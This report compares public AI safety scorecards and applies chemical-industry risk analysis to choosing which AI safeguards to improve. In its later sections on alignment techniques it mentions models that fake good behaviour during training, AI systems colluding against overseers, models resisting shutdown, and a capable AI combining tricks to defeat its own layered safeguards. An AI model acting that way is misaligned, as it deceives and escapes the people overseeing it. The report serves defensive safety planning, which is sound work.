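|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
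| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The researchers made the benchmark demanding because they wanted to compare AI companies with industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They calculated that a company matching the best framework on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. It is therefore hard to argue that low scores only reflect an impossible standard, although practices that suit one company may not suit another.

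The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They were not necessarily lenient, since someone who knows the criteria can write a document that meets them.

### One score from the bottom up

Amazon's score for risk treatment starts with containment measures, which protect a model against theft. Amazon's framework devotes nearly three pages to these measures and names specific encryption standards, so it scored 90% for defining them precisely. It scored 50% for proof that they are sufficient, because Amazon uses formal methods to verify some of them. Definition counts for 60% of the containment score and proof for 40%, so Amazon's total for containment is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74%, the highest of any company.

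| Level | Components, with weights in brackets | Amazon's score |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Definition 90% (60%), proof 50% (40%) | 74% |
| All measures | Containment 74% (35%), deployment 25% (35%), assurance 10% (30%) | 38% |
| Risk treatment | All measures 38% (50%), monitoring 8% (50%) | 23% |
| Overall | Identification 11%, analysis 16%, treatment 23%, governance 21% (25% each) | 18% |

"Deployment" here means safeguards against misuse, and "assurance" means evidence that a model will not cause harm even if it has dangerous abilities. The published weights give 12% for assurance, but the table of results has 10%. The difference disappears in rounding at the next level.

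If a company's score for outside verification is higher than its average for definition and proof, it replaces that average in the containment score. Amazon scored 0% for outside verification, so this rule did not change its containment score.

### Changing the weights

Amazon has the highest score of all twelve companies for its measures, but comes sixth for risk treatment because its framework has so little about monitoring. Recalculating from the published scores shows how much depends on the even split between the two:

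| Weight on measures / monitoring | Amazon | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Amazon's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 (published) | 23% | 38% | 41% | 27% | 28% | 6th |
| 80 / 20 | 32% | 37% | 36% | 28% | 27% | 3rd |
| 100 / 0 | 38% | 37% | 32% | 29% | 27% | 1st |

None of these weights is right for every threat. Amazon's high score comes from protection against theft, which matters a great deal against a foreign intelligence service that wants the model but does little to stop a novice from asking a hosted chatbot about pathogens. The deployment score is the relevant one for the novice. Amazon scores 25% on deployment, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie for first at 40%.

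That tie is based only on the companies' documents. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that when FAR.AI attacked later models from the same three companies, only Google's failed.

The top of the overall ranking is just as sensitive. Without governance, OpenAI would lead with 33% to Anthropic's 29%, and G42 would drop from third to fifth. Reducing governance's weight to a little below 20% would be enough to put OpenAI ahead.

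A single criterion, however, can carry too little weight for its importance. Anthropic scored 50% for its policy on pausing development when protection falls short. In February 2026, after the assessment had closed, it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. If the raters had cut the pausing score to zero and changed nothing else, Anthropic's overall score would have dropped by about 1.6 points, putting it behind OpenAI. That is a small penalty for dropping what many readers would consider the central promise of such a policy.

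### The lowest scores

Stelling and colleagues call risk analysis and evaluation the weakest dimension, although its median score of 17% is one percentage point above that of risk identification. A company that copied the best framework on every criterion would score only 39% on it, compared with 75% on governance. They suggest that companies could adopt governance practices from banking or aviation but have not, while good methods for setting an acceptable level of AI risk may not exist yet.

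Some of the individual results are lower still:

- All twelve companies scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.
- Nine scored 0% for looking for previously unknown kinds of risk, and none scored above 10%.
- None scored above 10% for numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.
- The median for assurance, the category for measures against loss of human control over AI, was 6%. OpenAI had the highest score, 30%.

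These low scores have different causes. A company can promise in one sentence not to interfere with evaluators, if it is willing to risk embarrassment. Reliable protection against loss of control is an unsolved research problem, and a company that admits this by describing a research programme gets a low score for doing so. A developer using the scores to set priorities would need to tell these two kinds of low score apart.

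The scores can't show which stage of development needs attention. The deployment category combines refusal training, which happens in post-training, with content filters, usage monitoring and identity checks. A company that relies entirely on one of these could get the same score as a company that uses all of them lightly. The study's glossary doesn't include data filtering among its examples for any category of measure.

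### Two scorecards with broader evidence

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) appeared in July. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies and gave it to seven outside experts in AI and governance, who graded the companies from A+ to F in six domains. Each expert graded only some domains and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

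AI Lab Watch (Stein-Perlman, 2025), the work of one person, lists actions that companies could take to improve safety and records public information about what they are doing. Stein-Perlman launched the current version in May 2025 and stopped maintaining it that September.

| | SaferAI's evaluation | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Four researchers | Seven outside experts | One person |
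| Evidence | Safety frameworks only | Public documents, safety benchmarks, news reports, company survey | Public information |
| Companies | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Weights | Fixed and published | Left to each expert within a domain | Set by the author's view of importance |

Neither of the broader scorecards is organised by stage. Several of the Index's 37 indicators concern testing before release and others concern harm afterwards, but none covers data selection or pre-training. The Index does include some information about timing that a framework might not contain. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff.

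The Index also comes closer to measuring effects, since its domain on current harms includes safety benchmark results and a record of serious incidents. Meta got a C- for its safety framework, while the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have not published one, each got a D-. On current harms, Meta got a D- and the other two each got a C-. That domain also covers privacy and military use, so the grades don't cleanly compare plans with results, but they are a good reason not to infer one from the other.

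Anthropic came first in the Index with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta came fourth with a D+, although it had finished just ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's evaluation. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their exclusive focus on frameworks. The other scorecards also give credit for safety research and the documentation of individual models. Meta's framework has more explicit threat scenarios, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to discretion.

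### Where the scorecards agree

All three scorecards give companies very low marks for preparing for AI systems that people might fail to control. In the Index, no company got more than a D+ for "existential safety", and six of the nine failed. In AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman gave companies between 2% and 8% for preventing scheming, meaning an AI system's covert pursuit of its own aims. SaferAI's median score for the corresponding measures was 6%.

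The agreement among the three scorecards is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be, because the Future of Life Institute drew on the other two. It took its indicators for safety frameworks and some of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, and its existential safety domain used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' research. The experts still graded the evidence themselves, so the agreement carries some weight.

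The agreement is mostly that companies lack a credible plan, which doesn't show how well any particular measure would work. Some of the Index's reviewers also judged the strength of individual measures. One objected to relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention". But this is one reviewer's argument, and the institute publishes only combined grades, so readers can't tell how much it affected them.

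The three scorecards treat protection against model theft very differently because they use different standards and evidence. SaferAI gave Anthropic 40% and Google DeepMind 25%. Stein-Perlman gave them 3% and 5%, because he asked whether they were preparing to withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers, roughly RAND's fifth security level. The Index doesn't grade it, since companies rarely disclose what they spend on securing their models.

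### Objections and the raters' replies

A company may have excellent security but, on sensible legal advice, describe it only vaguely in its safety framework. Stelling and colleagues accept that such a company could score below a less careful one. They reply that their criteria cover practices companies ought to document publicly, and that exposure to legal liability is part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. This is a fair defence of the score as a measure of accountability, but it implies that the score may be a poor measure of safety.

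The Future of Life Institute surveys companies and, for Chinese developers, summarizes the regulations they work under, to help distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. Five of the nine companies answered the survey. The institute acknowledges that it still has difficulty making this distinction.

A company can score well for detailed promises without proof that it keeps them. xAI committed in its framework to sharing the results of its evaluations, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. Stelling and colleagues cite this case and state that they assess whether a commitment exists, not the quality of the process behind it. A company could therefore get full marks for defining a danger threshold even if it set that threshold far too high.

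They also found that 16 of the 65 highest scores went to companies other than the five leading developers. One explanation they offer is that a company with less capable models can promise more because it is less likely to have to deliver. They propose independent auditing as a remedy and give points for it, but they again base those points on what the framework says about audits.

The scale is likely to be misunderstood because its description of a perfect score includes the words "Implementation is exemplary", although the raters saw only documents. When SaferAI released an earlier round of these ratings in July 2025, Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described a score of 100% as meaning that a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way.

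The three groups respond quite differently to the criticism that weights embody the raters' views. SaferAI publishes fixed weights, so anyone can recalculate the results. The Future of Life Institute relies on its experts' judgement, and admits that this makes the grades less consistent. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation with other weights. Its choice of indicators is also a kind of weighting. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another records whether the company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

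In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mainly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then had so many numbers, he answered that they were much better than nothing. Another reader called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% meant. SaferAI's written scale makes the meaning of its scores clearer, but averaging those scores treats the steps between them as equal, which an ordinal scale doesn't guarantee.

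### Whether grades have changed anything

No company is publicly known to have changed a safety measure because of a grade. The closest example is a change in disclosure. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute announced that five companies had answered its survey for the first time (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). xAI did not answer the next survey.

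Several companies have published fuller frameworks since the grading began, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the Index. Approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States are at least as good an explanation for this as the grading. But while outside groups were grading them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to the Index's reviewers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

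Stelling and colleagues expect public assessment to encourage companies to improve by affecting their reputations. Their support for this is thin. They cite four works, including a study of contraceptive use among Nigerian school pupils, and none is about AI companies.

A company might respond to a grade without changing its risk-reduction measures. In SaferAI's ranking, OpenAI scored 0% for stating how often it evaluates its models, while Anthropic scored 100%. If OpenAI published a fixed schedule that earned full marks, it could gain about 1.25 points and tie with Anthropic for first place without running any more tests.

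## Deciding which defence to improve first

A developer that wants to reduce risk, and not just earn a better grade, has to choose which measure to improve first. The common advice is to fix the weakest, because a chain breaks at its weakest link. Some systems do behave like that. Böhme and Moore (2010), in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, point out that the most careless programmer in a software company can introduce a critical flaw, however good everyone else's code is.

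Unlike the links of a chain, the measures that protect an AI model are often arranged so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. This arrangement is called defence in depth. Ee and colleagues quote the US nuclear regulator's principle that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". Since one failed layer isn't enough to cause harm, the weakest layer isn't obviously the one to improve first. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) remarks that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", but chemical engineers have a method for estimating a layer's worth.

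### Layers of protection analysis

AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, traces the standard book on layers of protection analysis, published in 2001, to a 1997 workshop. British regulators asked fuel companies to use the method after the Buncefield disaster of December 2005, when a petrol tank overflowed for about 26 minutes and the vapour exploded.

The analysis covers one cause and one harm at a time:

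1. Estimate how many times a year the dangerous event starts.
2. List the measures that could stop it and estimate each one's probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that it fails when needed.
3. Multiply these numbers to get the expected number of harmful events a year.
4. Compare the result with a target. Any excess is the risk gap that further measures have to close.

With three measures, the formula is

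harmful events per year = attempts per year × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

In an invented example, novices make 10 attempts a year to get weapon instructions from a hosted model. Refusal training fails in 30% of attempts, usage monitoring in 20% and the content filter in 10%. The result is 10 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06 harmful events a year, or about one every 17 years. If the target is 0.01 a year, or one a century, the risk is six times the target.

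The table shows the yearly number of harmful events after two kinds of improvement to a single measure:

| Measure improved | Failure probability now | After halving it | After cutting it by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Usage monitoring | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.045 |
| Content filter | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Halving any of the three probabilities halves the product, so it makes no difference which one the developer halves. A fixed cut of 0.05 helps most at the content filter, the strongest measure, because refusal training and monitoring together let through 6% of attempts and a better filter acts on all of those. Better refusal training helps only with the 2% of attempts that would get past both monitoring and the filter. The arithmetic therefore does not support the common advice, and for equal fixed cuts it supports the opposite.

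The calculation is reliable only if the layers are listed correctly. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes mistakes British inspectors found in the fuel companies' studies. Under the European standard the companies were following, a measure counts as a layer only if it addresses the specific event, works independently of the other layers, performs dependably and can be checked regularly. Many companies listed an alarm but left out the worker who had to respond and the means of stopping the fuel. Similarly, the 20% for usage monitoring must include cases where an alert goes off and nobody acts in time.

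Some companies also counted a safeguard as protection against an event that its own failure had started. If a tank overfills because its gauge sticks, that gauge cannot also warn of the rising fuel. A developer would make the same mistake by counting refusal training as protection in a scenario that begins with someone removing it from an open-weight model.

The numbers also need evidence. One engineer told the inspectors that he did not know where his company's figures for human error came from, only that the company had always used them. The European standard limits the effect of optimistic estimates by capping the credit for a tank's ordinary control system at a tenfold reduction in risk. AI developers could adopt similar caps for measures they have tested only lightly.

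### When the weakest measure should come first

The common advice to improve the weakest measure first needs a further premise, such as that weak measures take less work to improve. A developer might halve the failures of a neglected measure with a few obvious repairs, while halving those of a good content filter might take months of research. If both projects halve the risk and one takes half the work, the developer should do that one first.

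It can often make sense to improve the weakest measure first, but that depends on why it is weak. Unlearning, for example, is still weak despite years of research, so a developer might spend a lot on it and reduce the risk very little. Neglect is a better sign than weakness that a measure would be cheap to improve.

The other candidate is that an attacker can choose a route that only the weak measure guards. Suppose the chat website in the example has all three measures, but the programming interface has only refusal training. An attempt through the website succeeds 0.6% of the time and an attempt through the interface 30% of the time. With 10 attempts a year, the expected numbers of harmful events are:

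| Change | Attackers split evenly between routes | All attackers choose the interface |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.53 | 3 |
| Halve the content filter's failures | 1.515 | 3 |
| Halve refusal training's failures | 0.765 | 1.5 |
| Put all three measures on both routes | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Now the common advice works. Better refusal training halves the risk, while a better content filter achieves almost nothing because it isn't on the route that matters. But the developer would do far better to extend the existing filter and monitoring to the interface. That wouldn't make any measure stronger, so someone who thinks only about the strength of each measure could easily miss it.

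Attackers move to unguarded routes. When British banks began to require a PIN for card payments in shops, fraud in shops fell, but criminals switched to foreign cash machines and to payments made without the card present. Böhme and Moore write that the banks had correctly expected losses from lost and stolen cards in Britain to fall but had not foreseen how quickly the criminals would adapt.

Like the banks, a defender may not know which link is weakest. Böhme and Moore model a defender who faces 25 possible attacks and has only rough estimates of what each would cost the attacker. In every round, the attacker uses the cheapest unblocked attack if it is profitable. With perfect knowledge, the defender blocks 11 attacks at the start and suffers no attacks. When uncertainty is high, a defender with only one chance to invest blocks nothing, because any choice is too likely to be wrong. A defender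 who can invest again later first blocks seven attacks, waits to see which others the attacker uses, and then blocks those. With this strategy, attacks occur in about 16% of rounds.

Waiting for an attack to reveal the weak route is sensible in the model because each attack costs $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million, but it would be a terrible way to learn about a route to a biological weapon. Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's own losses, but most victims of an epidemic would have no connection with the AI developer. For severe harms, the developer has to find the weak route by testing, before an attacker does.

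### Failures with a common cause

Multiplying failure probabilities is correct only if the measures fail independently. Chambers and Pearson describe a fuel site where one worker read the level in a tank from a gauge and a colleague checked it by dipping the tank. The company's study gave each of them an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get one error in a million. But people who work together are likely to make related mistakes, and official guidance warns that a second check may not reduce errors much. Specialists also considered 0.001 very low even for one worker.

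A single accident can also disable safeguards that seem separate. Ee and colleagues recount how an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One of them had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the aircraft breaking up made two more useless, so only a low-voltage switch prevented the explosion.

In a common-cause failure, one condition defeats several measures at once. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of protection at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, gives a simple formula for two barriers. Extended to three measures, it becomes

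P = q + (1 − q)p₁p₂p₃

P is the probability that all three measures fail, and q is the probability that a common cause makes them fail together. The other three probabilities apply when the common cause is absent.

In the novice example, the common cause might be a list of dangerous topics that the developer used to train the model's refusals, the content filter and the monitor. If the list left out a pathogen, all three measures could miss a request about it. Suppose this happens in 2% of attempts, so q = 0.02. Then P = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.006, or about 0.026, and 10 annual attempts lead to about 0.26 harmful events a year. That is more than four times the earlier estimate and 26 times the target.

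| Change | Harmful events per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.259 |
| Halve any one measure's failure probability | 0.229 |
| Make any one measure perfect except for the common cause | 0.200 |
| Halve q | 0.159 |

Halving q reduces the risk more here than perfecting any one of the three measures. In general, halving q helps more than halving one measure's failure probability whenever q is larger than p₁p₂p₃, which is 0.006 in this example. As the measures improve, that product shrinks, so common causes account for more of the remaining risk.

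Testing the measures one at a time would probably not reveal the common cause, because their failure rates would look much like the original ones. With the common cause included, refusal training would fail in 31.4% of attempts, monitoring in 21.6% and the filter in 11.8%. A developer who multiplied these rates would expect 0.08 harmful events a year, less than a third of the true number. To detect the common cause, the developer has to record whether the same attempts defeat all three measures, or look for parts that the measures share.

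Several measures may not be independent, even if they are built differently. Sakharov notes that the accelerator's monitoring systems measure different physical quantities but may all depend on the same equipment to dump the beam. Similarly, a developer could have several excellent monitors but only one, unreliable way to stop a model, as OpenAI found in September.

Software has the same weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. Other researchers repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found many shared failures. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports that, in tests of layered safeguards for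 AI agents, similar checks tend to miss the same dangerous actions.

A developer can reduce q by making the measures depend on different things. In the example, separate teams could compile the topic lists, or the monitor could look for suspicious account behaviour instead of forbidden subjects. The second change might help even if it made the monitor slightly worse when tested alone.

### Overlap between alignment techniques

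Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine weaknesses shared by alignment methods, which aim to make AI systems behave safely. As an illustration, they consider ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

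They compare seven techniques:

- Human feedback is the usual reinforcement learning from people's ratings.
- AI feedback replaces or supplements those ratings with ratings from another AI model, which follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it will do better than its supervisor.
- Debate trains two AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
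- Representation engineering finds and changes the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty. Circuit breaking belongs to this family.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person split a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result.

For each technique, Dung and Mai ask whether it has a non-negligible chance of failing under seven conditions. "Cost" in the table below means developers are unwilling or unable to accept the technique's expense or the loss of performance it causes. "Capability" means AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps. "Deception" means models learn early in training to fake good behaviour, and "collusion" means AI systems cooperate against the people overseeing them. "Emergent misalignment" is broad misbehaviour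 that follows narrow training, for example on insecure computer code. "Evaluation" means judging work is not much easier than doing it. "Generalisation" means a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Safe | Fails | Fails | Safe | Fails | Fails | Fails |
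| AI feedback | Safe | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weak-to-strong | Safe | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Debate | Unclear | Fails | Safe | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Representation engineering | Safe | Safe | Fails | Safe | Safe | Safe | Fails |
| Scientist AI | Fails | Unclear | Safe | Unclear | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Iterated amplification | Fails | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe | Fails |

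AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six weaknesses, and human feedback shares five of them. These three are also the techniques that need few resources and fit easily into current training methods, but Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone is very risky. Dangerous generalisation is the most common weakness, affecting every technique except Scientist AI.

The paper's main advice is to favour research on techniques whose failures are not highly correlated with those of the others, often even over techniques that fail less. It highlights the combination of debate and representation engineering, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. In the table, dangerous generalisation is the only condition that makes both fail. The paper also recommends more research on generalisation.

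Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses in theory, but private companies are unlikely to accept the loss of performance. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might accept it, and consider Scientist AI the more practical of the two. They also see some value in keeping techniques in reserve, so that developers can change methods if, for example, models begin to resist being shut down.

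Cost differs from the other weaknesses because it can prevent a technique from being used at all. If debate turns out to be too expensive to use, representation engineering will lack the protection against deception that debate would have provided. Combining techniques may also be difficult. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model gains its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas current models gain most of their abilities in pre-training. The techniques that overlap least with current practice may therefore be the hardest to add to it.

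There are good reasons to treat the table as a set of hypotheses. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain, and their text contradicts the table in places. The text says that the AI systems used in iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks the technique as safe against both. The text also calls high capability a failure mode for Scientist AI, while the table leaves this unclear. One passage says that representation engineering avoids the generalisation problem, but the table and the detailed analysis both say it doesn't.

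Even a correct table would not show how correlated the techniques' failures are. Suppose two techniques each fail on half of all deceptive models. Both would get the same mark, but they might fail together on half of all deceptive models, on a quarter or on none. Researchers can use theory to identify a condition that might defeat both techniques, but they have to test both on the same models to find out how often it does.

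A commenter on an article in the online magazine Foom about the paper went further, arguing that studying the correlation between failures doesn't matter because an intelligent adversary can cause failures to coincide when they normally wouldn't. This is a serious problem for calculations that treat attacks like random equipment faults, because a skilled attacker who knows one way past the filter and another past the monitor may use both at once.

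But the conclusion goes too far. When two measures have different weaknesses, an attacker has to find two tricks that work together, instead of the single trick that would defeat measures with a shared weakness. This takes more skill and may make the answer less useful, and many novices would fail. The objection is stronger when the attacker is a highly capable AI system looking for ways around its own safeguards, which is the case the commenter had in mind.

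The comparison also leaves out most of the measures that AI companies use to control running systems. Dung and Mai set aside monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, though they note that these are promising additions because they work so differently. A developer therefore can't use their table to decide whether to improve a content filter or the team that responds to its alerts.

### A procedure for choosing

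A developer could combine these considerations in six steps:

1. Choose one threat scenario and a target, and estimate the current risk as a range.
2. List possible projects. Include covering an unguarded route, removing a common cause and restricting access, as well as improving existing measures.
3. Estimate the yearly risk with and without each project, keeping the rest of the system the same.
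4. Estimate each project's cost and how long it will take, and count only the risk it removes once it is ready.
5. Compare all the combinations of projects that the budget allows.
6. Before committing, ask whether a test could change the choice, and run the test if the expected gain is worth its cost and delay.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, show how to carry out the first and third steps. They estimate the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step of the attack and the damage from a successful attack. These estimates show where projects can act. Closing accounts may reduce the number of attempts, a content filter may reduce the chance of success, and better preparation for epidemics may reduce the damage.

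Continuing the novice example with the common cause included, suppose the developer has $2 million and three possible projects. The costs and times are invented.

| Project | Cost | Months until ready | Harmful events prevented in two years | Prevented per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve refusal training's failures | $0.5 million | 1 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| Halve the content filter's failures | $1 million | 3 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
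| Halve the common cause | $2 million | 6 | 0.149 | 0.075 |

Refusal training is the weakest measure and offers the best value per dollar, so a developer with $2 million who works down a list would pay for it first. The remaining $1.5 million would not cover work on the common cause, so the developer would improve the filter next. Together these two projects prevent about 0.082 harmful events in two years, while spending the whole budget on the common cause prevents 0.149.

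The best choice also depends on whether projects are likely to fail together. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argues that funding projects from the top of a priority list does not achieve the greatest reduction in risk when their uncertain benefits are correlated. Suppose a developer can afford two of three projects and needs only one to work. Two of them have a 60% chance each but rely on the same assumption, so they succeed or fail together. The third has a 50% chance, independent of the other two. Choosing the top two gives a 60% chance of success, while choosing one of them and the third gives 80% (1 − 0.4 × 0.5). Cox recommends choosing a portfolio of projects, as an investor would, instead of ranking them individually.

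In the novice example, all three projects together would still leave about 0.11 harmful events a year, 11 times the target. The developer could not see this from a ranking of the projects, because a ranking only compares them with each other. The developer would have to look for other measures, restrict access to the model or delay its release.

#### Uncertainty and the value of testing

Every number in such a calculation is uncertain, but some uncertainties affect the result much more than others. In the example, varying refusal training's failure probability from 0.2 to 0.4 moves the risk only from 0.24 to 0.28 harmful events a year, while varying q from 0.001 to 0.05 moves it from 0.07 to 0.56. Another month of testing refusal training would therefore hardly narrow the risk estimate, while a search for common causes could change it greatly. Murray and colleagues recommend using risk models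 to find the largest uncertainties and directing further evaluations there. They ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each number, then run many simulations to see how the uncertainties combine.

Those ranges cover only scenarios someone has thought of. When an electrical fault damaged the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, several tonnes of helium escaped into the tunnel. Sakharov reports that the flow was well above the worst case that an earlier risk analysis had considered credible.

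The value of a test depends on whether it could change a decision. Suppose the developer can carry out only one project and thinks the common cause is equally likely to affect 2% of attempts or none. For simplicity, assume that work on the common cause and work on refusal training cost the same and take equally long. Without a test, work on the common cause is the better choice, since it would prevent an average of 0.050 harmful events a year, against 0.030 for refusal training. A perfect test would let the developer choose correctly in either case, raising the average to 0.065.

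The test would therefore reduce the expected number of harmful events by 0.015 a year. If it delayed the work by a month, the gain would outweigh the lost time a little over four months after the developer could have finished without the test. Real tests are imperfect, so their gains would take longer to outweigh the delay. A test that would lead to the same choice whatever its result has no value for this decision, though it may be useful for other decisions.

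The same reasoning can justify spending on early security work. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends Böhme and Moore's model to the period before a product's release. It treats early security engineering as a way both to reduce the defender's uncertainty about vulnerabilities and to make attacks more expensive. Red teaming an AI model before release does both if the developer fixes the flaws that testers find.

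#### What developers have published

Two published examples from AI developers cover parts of this procedure. Cunningham and colleagues compared Anthropic's classifiers, but the comparison involved only one type of measure. OpenAI described the changes it made after the September pause but did not separate their effects.

In companies' safety frameworks, by contrast, a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities generally triggers a set of measures that the company chose in advance. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the method of Murray and colleagues to cyberattacks, objects that this approach never measures the risk itself, so nobody can know how much the measures reduce it or whether they are sufficient.

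British fuel companies had to go further, because regulators asked 50 sites for a layers of protection analysis with a stated target and evidence for each number. Chambers and Pearson add that where some risk remained, a company might need a cost-benefit analysis to show that it had reduced the risk as far as was reasonably practicable. Inspectors found many errors in the companies' analyses, which suggests that AI developers' first attempts would need outside review too.
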